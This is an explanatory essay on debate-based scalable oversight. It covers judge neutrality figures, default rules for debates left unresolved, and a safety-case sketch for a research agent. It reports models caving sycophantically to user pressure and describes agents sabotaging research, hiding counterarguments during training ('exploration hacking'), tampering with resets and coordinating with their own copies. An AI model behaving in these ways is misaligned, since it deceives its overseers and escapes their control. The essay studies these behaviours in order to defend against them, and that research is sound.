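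When people move further apart after seeing the same evidence, that doesn't prove they are biased. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies on whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that ideal Bayesian reasoners could do the same if they thought that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most researchers disagreed with them. A study supporting their own view would then be more surprising, and so more informative, than one opposing it. This doesn't show that the participants reasoned this well. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) finds that public evidence can drive two Bayesians to opposite extremes on every issue, but that Bayesian reasoning can't produce some even stronger forms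 of divergence.

If Alice and Bob were judges, she would accept the claim that the product is safe and he would reject it, whichever answer was the default. Repeating the announcement in the debate wouldn't help much, since hearing it once barely changes their trust in the firm (from 90% to 89% for Alice, and from 20% to 18% for Bob). The debaters would do better to argue about whether the firm is honest. If they proved that it is, both judges would put the probability that the product is safe at 89%, and if they proved that it isn't, both would put it at 20%. But the judges may not both trust the source of the evidence about the firm, so this works only if the debate reaches something they do both trust. In the experiments with hidden stories, that was the software that verified quotations. Debates about COVID-19 had nothing equivalent, which may be one reason they helped sceptical judges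 less.

### Verdicts on questions that divide people

Some questions divide people even when they agree about sources. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, or whether doctors should paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people agreed.

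They tested five AI models from 2023 and 2024 in several roles. A model answering a question could call it debatable. A model acting as judge either scored each of two short opposing answers from 0 to 10 or compared them directly. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy gave the verdict. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on 100 controversial questions, mostly about politics and society. For judges, neutral means a tie.

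| Model | Answering | Scoring answers separately | Comparing answers | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 32% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 26% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 30% | 13% | 38% |

The pattern was similar on most other subjects, though the two Llama models became more neutral after debates about some ambiguous texts. The judges could declare a tie, so they didn't strictly have to choose. Leaving out the neutral option also made a difference on a set of questions with conflicting evidence online, where GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when the instructions offered a neutral answer and 31% when they didn't.

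These figures probably overstate how often the judges took sides on the issue itself. Judges who compared answers had to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so they could prefer the better-written answer without agreeing with it. When they scored answers separately, the gap between winner and loser averaged only about one point out of ten. Because the share of ties depended mainly on the judge, Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges keep their own stance whoever debates. But the share of ties doesn't show which side won the other debates.

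Using the verdicts as training rewards could still do harm. If 55% of people would answer yes to a question and the judge always rewards yes, the trained model may never learn that 45% would answer no. Judges can also have their own defaults. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges tended to answer no on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. Changing the debate's rule for ties would not remove this tendency.

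### Would ideal discussion lead to agreement?

People may disagree about values only because they lack information, time or clear thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues find a common assumption behind such proposals, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people in ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

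Leibo and colleagues doubt this assumption and think it can be dropped, much as mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry. They argue that disagreements about values, such as whether a fair division should be equal or depend on need, effort or rank, persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Societies stay together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which work without agreement on values. Leibo and colleagues want each AI system to follow the norms of the community it serves, with many centres of authority instead of one.

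Nobody has observed a discussion under ideal conditions, so disagreement among real people can't show that ideal people would disagree, nor can it support the hope that they would agree. Leibo and colleagues also refuse to assume convergence on factual questions, since they regard standards of evidence as products of culture. This is harder to accept, because an overloaded bridge will collapse whatever its inspectors count as evidence. Leibo and colleagues grant that better information and discussion may resolve some disagreements, and the example of the inspectors gives a better reason to expect others to last.

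In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe the ideal as "reflective equilibrium", the answers people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding their biases. They expect people and cultures to disagree about some actions even then, but they think better questions can remove part of the disagreement. For example, a question could ask people whether they prefer A or B in light of a particular argument, instead of asking for their immediate preference. Training judges might help too. They warn that debate could also make a judge's prejudices worse if the judge welcomes arguments that support them.

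They suggest an experiment on hiring. Employers have responded differently to identical résumés depending on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. In a debate, an argument for rejecting someone because of their name might look obviously racist, so some judges might ignore it. Most people agree that the name should be irrelevant, so researchers could check whether debate made the decision depend less on it, without knowing whom the employer should hire.

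### Keeping disagreement in view

An AI system can also hide a disagreement by agreeing with whoever it is talking to. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, want AI systems to do three things when values conflict: say that a view is one of several ("scoping"), point out the conflict ("signalling"), and change position only for a reason ("repair"). Their score for a reply that follows pressure from the user is

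*S* × *G* × *R*,

where *S* and *G* are 1 if the reply includes scoping and signalling and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 for a change based on reasons or a justified refusal to change, ½ for a mixed case, and 0 for giving in. Because the three are multiplied, a reply that lacks any of them scores 0.

In each test conversation, a user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without offering new evidence or arguments. In one illustration, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The system first warns against the plan, but after the user complains that the system is too cautious, it replies that going ahead "makes sense".

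| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position based on reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score (from 0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The models did best when facts could settle the claim and worst on personal and professional matters. The study is small, and its design makes low scores likely. The users gave no new reasons, so a model could change its mind for a good reason only if it thought of that reason itself. Raters counted unclear cases as giving in. In a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user wasn't always a mistake.

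Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that raters have to decide what counts as a reason. A rater who accepts only published research will score a change prompted by personal experience or a religious tradition differently from one who accepts those too. They suggest reporting how scores vary between such raters. In a standard debate, the debaters can't give in, so the transcript shows their disagreement, but a verdict that names only the winner doesn't.

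### What a true answer could be

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a society that unanimously approved of slavery was mistaken. Persistent disagreement doesn't show that a moral question has no answer, just as it doesn't show that there is no answer to whether parallel universes exist. Debate could then converge on the truth about values in the same sense as for facts, but experimenters can't easily check whether it has, because they have no undisputed list of correct moral answers. Irving and Askell leave open whether anything is good in this objective sense, but point out that nobody can yet use it as a target for training.

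Non-realists deny that moral truth is independent of people's attitudes. Some take the true answer to be what people would accept after ideal reflection. They too can criticise a slave-owning society's approval of slavery if it depended on false beliefs about the people it enslaved or on principles it refused to apply to them. On this view, a debate can get the answer wrong, and researchers could look for errors by comparing its verdicts with what the same judges conclude after much longer thought. If reflection leads people to different answers, a verdict can be correct only relative to a person or a community. Irving and Askell describe a game in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The right amount to return may be at least half in one community and different in another. Other non-realists think moral statements express attitudes and are not true or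 false in any substantial sense, so a debate about them has no truth to converge on.

Most practical questions also contain parts that have a true answer on any of these views. Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit that would prevent two deaths a year and add a million hours a year to drivers' journeys. Debaters can test both numbers. They can also point out to a judge who opposes the limit that he supported a hospital programme that took more time per life saved, and ask him what the difference is. If one judge still thinks preventing a death is worth 500,000 hours and another doesn't, a realist will say that at least one of them is wrong, while someone who thinks the answer depends on each person's values can say that both are right. A verdict that says only "lower the limit" favours one judge's values over the other's, even if no argument settled which to prefer.

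## How should oversight treat disagreements that a debate leaves open?

The town in the last example will have a speed limit whatever its judges conclude. If they can't agree, the old limit stays in force, even though nobody has shown that it is right. When a debate used for oversight stays open, some default also takes effect without being shown right, and designers can choose that default by considering how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

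### Putting a price on mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. If correct decisions cost nothing, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and rejecting has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is cheaper if

(1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, which is the same as *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*).

Suppose the claim is that a new AI system is safe to deploy. If deploying an unsafe system is a loss of 9 and holding back a safe one is a loss of 1, the developer should accept the claim only when its probability is above 9/10. At 80%, the expected loss is 1.8 from accepting and 0.8 from rejecting, so the developer should hold the system back even though it is probably safe. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.45 from accepting and 0.95 from rejecting, so the developer should deploy it.

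The developer makes the same decision if the debate is instead about whether the system is unsafe, because the two costs swap places and the threshold falls to 0.1. But a developer who rejected every claim the debaters failed to prove would hold the system back under one wording and deploy it under the other.

In the earlier example of 100 claims, the arguments left 60 open, of which 15 were true. If accepting a false claim is a loss of 9 and rejecting a true one is a loss of 1, rejecting all 60 gives a total loss of 15 and accepting them gives 405. But suppose the claims are warnings about dangerous flaws, so that ignoring a true one is a loss of 9 and investigating a false one is a loss of 1. Accepting all 60 then gives a total loss of 45 and rejecting them gives 135, so accepting is the better default even though three in four of the open claims are false.

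The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. With losses of 9 and 1, acting on those verdicts would do more harm on average than ignoring them.

### Why the same default can be a bad reward

A strict threshold may be suitable for deciding whether to act on a claim but not for deciding whether to reward the model that made it. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for each claim the procedure accepts and 0 for each it rejects. The table uses invented figures for how often the arguments establish a claim, refute it or leave it open.

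| Claim | Established | Refuted | Open | Average reward if open claims fail | If they pass | If they earn ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and familiar | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True but hard to defend | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| False but persuasive | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| False and too obscure to refute | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

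If claims that a debate leaves open are treated as failing, the model gets more reward for a persuasive falsehood than for a truth that is hard to defend. It gets the most reward by sticking to familiar truths, so it may stop reporting the subtle flaws that overseers most need to know about. The default has this effect because the arguments settle 80% of the debates about persuasive falsehoods but only 20% of those about difficult truths. In the earlier example of a solver in training, they settled the same share of debates about correct and incorrect solutions, so the default didn't change which solutions training favoured.

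Letting open claims pass fixes this, but then an obscure falsehood scores almost as high as the truth. Giving open claims half a point ranks both truths above both falsehoods in this example. This may not be enough in practice, because Kenton and colleagues' early training runs with draws did no better than runs without a critic. Developers could also leave open debates out of training. A model would then face no penalty for raising a difficult truth, but also none for telling a lie that it could keep open.

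The rule for deciding whether to deploy a system can differ from the rule for rewarding the debaters. If the judge ends a debate 80% confident that a system is safe, the developer can refuse to deploy it and still give 0.8 of the reward to the debater who argued that it was safe. This rewards persuasion as well as truth, but a debater whose good argument falls just short of the deployment threshold earns more than one whose lie was refuted.

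### What to do with an open question

| Response | Main cost | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the claim | Loses truths that are hard to support | The opponent stalls or confuses the judge |
| Keep the present state | Existing mistakes continue | Someone makes a change first, then prolongs the debate about it |
| Abstain and escalate | Takes reviewers' time and delays the decision | A debater who is losing creates doubt to get a second hearing |
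| Run more debates | Takes time and may repeat the same error | Someone repeats the debate until the verdict suits them |
| Enlarge the panel | Needs more judges, who may share mistakes | Someone picks or adds judges until the vote suits them |
| Record the split | Leaves somebody else to decide | A debater makes a settled question look disputed |

Rejecting a claim can change the status quo. If a system is already running and the debate about its safety stays open, rejecting the claim that it is safe means switching it off. Letting it run would keep the status quo, but would give its developer a reason to deploy before arguing that the system is safe.

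A debater gains by stalling whenever the default favours its side. Suppose a debater would win 40% of the debates that the arguments settle, but can keep 70% of all debates open. It wins 82% of all debates if the open ones are decided in its favour and 12% if they are decided against it. Wrongly siding with the staller may still do less harm than wrongly siding against it, as when a critic prolongs a debate about deploying a possibly unsafe system. The developer can then hold the system back without rewarding the critic for the delay. A critic that expects to lose would still prefer an open debate to a defeat, so the rules should also firmly limit the length of debates.

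Escalating to a human reviewer adds a third option with its own cost, *c*. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, the cheapest policy is to

reject if *p* < *c*/*r*, accept if *p* > 1 − *c*/*a*, and escalate in between.

If wrongly accepting a claim costs 9, wrongly rejecting one costs 1, and a review costs 0.3, the developer should reject claims with less than a 30% chance of being true, accept those above about 97%, and escalate the rest. A review that costs more than 0.9 is never worthwhile. If nothing distinguishes the 60 open claims from one another, reviewing them all would cost 18 and rejecting them all would cost 15, so review isn't worthwhile there either. Scalable oversight is also meant for questions that reviewers can't answer reliably, and their mistakes add to the cost of a review, *c*. Escalation still needs a temporary default, because something has to happen while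 the reviewer is working.

Repeating a debate is safe only if the designers fix the number of repetitions in advance. If a false claim has a 10% chance of passing one debate, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten. If it must pass all ten, it is extremely unlikely to be accepted, provided the errors are independent. But a true claim that passes each debate 90% of the time would then be accepted only 35% of the time.

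Panels of judges have a similar weakness. Suppose each judge independently has a 40% chance of accepting a false claim. Someone who can keep adding judges until a majority has voted to accept the claim will succeed two times in three. Fixing the panel's size in advance prevents this, though the judges' diversity may matter more than their number.

Recording the split works best when people disagree about values, because a single verdict hides how many of them disagree and why. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of common ground. It predicts how each member of a group would rank many possible drafts, runs a simulated election among the drafts, and revises the winner after the members criticise it. In the original study, the process stopped after one round of criticism.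 Groups finished less divided than they began, but the revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than the size of the minority justified. A reader would therefore need the vote counts as well as the statement to tell how the group was split.

Tessler and colleagues also discuss how to combine members' preferences. Adding up how strongly members like each statement could reward those who exaggerate, which is a reason to use rankings instead. Designers could also use a rule based only on the most dissatisfied member's preferences, which would give every dissenter nearly a veto.

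### Debate as part of a safety case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm where its developers plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They train the agent through prover-estimator debate and keep training it this way while it is in use.

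Debate training converges when further practice no longer improves the debaters, but this doesn't guarantee that their debates converge on the truth.

| Claim | Proposed support | Does it depend on debates converging on the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that efficient strong players exist, and evidence that training found them | No, it concerns skill at the game |
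| An agent that plays this well makes few mistakes | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Yes, directly |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on debates about the agent's answers and actions | Yes, because the verdicts provide the rewards |
| The setting can tolerate that many errors | Isolation, resets and an analysis of possible attacks | Partly, because debates also screen the finished papers |

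Buhl and colleagues argue that a skilled agent makes few mistakes by imagining a computation far too large to run, which would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge assess every line of debate. Their argument requires the real debate to give nearly the same answers as this computation, and the computation to be right about most tasks. The computation could be wrong if judges share a bias, or if a debater gives the same word different meanings in different subclaims, which prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise. Some truths may also be impossible to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which project will work, built up from many examples.

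If a question has no stable supporting argument, the protocol returns no answer, which Buhl and colleagues consider safe but not useful. Their view is reasonable if the question is whether to rely on a research result, since the developers can do without it. The lack of an answer is less reassuring if the question is whether to shut down a running system, because the system keeps running until somebody decides.

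A major gap in the sketch is exploration hacking, where a debater avoids trying certain strong counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. One proposed test is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The same test could show whether Alice had been winning by default because Bob had never learned to object.

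The claim about tolerating errors depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are harmful, and successful sabotage requires ten harmful actions in one run. If the errors are independent, ten or more will occur in only about one run in 25,000. But the average would also be 1% if every fifth run had ten harmful actions and the others had none. The limit on harmful actions therefore has to hold within each run. Buhl and colleagues also warn that the agent might interfere with the resets or coordinate with its copies in other runs.

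As a further safeguard, the developers use a paper only if it passes all of a fixed number of debates. This makes rejection the default, so they also reject some sound papers. Buhl and colleagues conclude that, even with these safeguards, the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after it has been built. An unresolved debate is a hazard that developers can plan for early by deciding what the agent may do while the question remains open.

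### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems much more capable than people. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

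The strongest reason for Yudkowsky's pessimism is that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who include Yudkowsky, argue that superintelligent systems would very likely pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build such systems with anything like current methods. They also point out that within a year, Go AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. If the abilities that matter for oversight grew as quickly, people would have little time to test debate on systems whose work they could still check.

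Irving's strongest reason for hope is that oversight may not have to work on the most capable systems at first. The safety-case sketch he co-wrote suggests that early systems in careful, low-stakes conditions could do essential alignment research that helps prevent later systems from causing a catastrophe. He doesn't think debate can settle every question. In an online discussion, he says debate requires, among other things, that the argument be stable and that Alice know how to answer its claims correctly.

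Despite this hope, he is not relaxed about the pace of AI development. In a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the right time to slow down is "now". He told the interviewer, Tom Reed, that he thinks the leading AI companies plan to deal with superintelligent misalignment through some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring.

A protocol that leaves many questions open can still be worth having if a system can do valuable alignment research without being capable enough to cause a disaster. Researchers could then use the answers the protocol does settle. If no such system is possible, returning no answer may just leave people to make a dangerous decision without help. The sketch covers only a slightly superhuman system, so even a completed version wouldn't address Yudkowsky's worry about much more capable ones.

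### What an experiment should report

Two procedures can have the same accuracy for very different reasons. Suppose each judges 100 claims and rejects any that the arguments leave open.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled by argument | 40 | 90 |
| Settled correctly | 36 | 76 |
| Open claims that are false | 45 | 5 |
| Open claims that are true | 15 | 5 |
| Right in total | 81 | 81 |
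| Right in total if open claims pass instead | 51 | 81 |
| Verdicts that change with the default | 60 | 10 |

A paper that reports 81% accuracy and nothing else makes these procedures look equally good at finding the truth. Researchers should say in advance what counts as settled, such as a judge's probability above 90% or below 10%. They should report how many debates met that standard, and give the accuracy of the verdicts separately for true and false claims, in both settled and open debates. They should also rerun the debates under the opposite default rule to measure how many verdicts depend on it.

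Readers also need to know what the judge would have decided without a debate. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges were little or no better at recognising subtly sabotaged research code with debate than when working alone. Many agents, each searching for one specific kind of sabotage, scored about 0.09 higher on AUROC than the lone judge, but the difference was within the noise.

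AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge that becomes equally more suspicious of every project rejects more of them, but its AUROC stays the same because the projects' order doesn't change. AUROC therefore measures how well a judge tells sabotaged projects from honest ones, regardless of where the threshold for rejection is set. It doesn't show how many honest projects the chosen threshold would reject, so researchers should report that too.

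If a procedure can abstain, its accuracy means little unless we also know what share of questions it answered. Wang and colleagues used a program that sent doubtful answers to a person. On some subjects, its accuracy on the questions it settled early was up to 22 percentage points higher than that of a rule that stops as soon as the agents agree. They attribute this to selection rather than better reasoning, since the program had left the doubtful questions to a person.

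Experiments also need enough debates to reveal important failures, such as obfuscated arguments. If these appear in 5% of debates, researchers need 59 debates for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and many more to measure how often they win. Researchers should include questions whose true answers are hard to defend. They should also report whether the debaters were trained to win, because a debater without that training has no reason to stall. Publishing the transcripts of debates left open would let others check whether a debater stalled.
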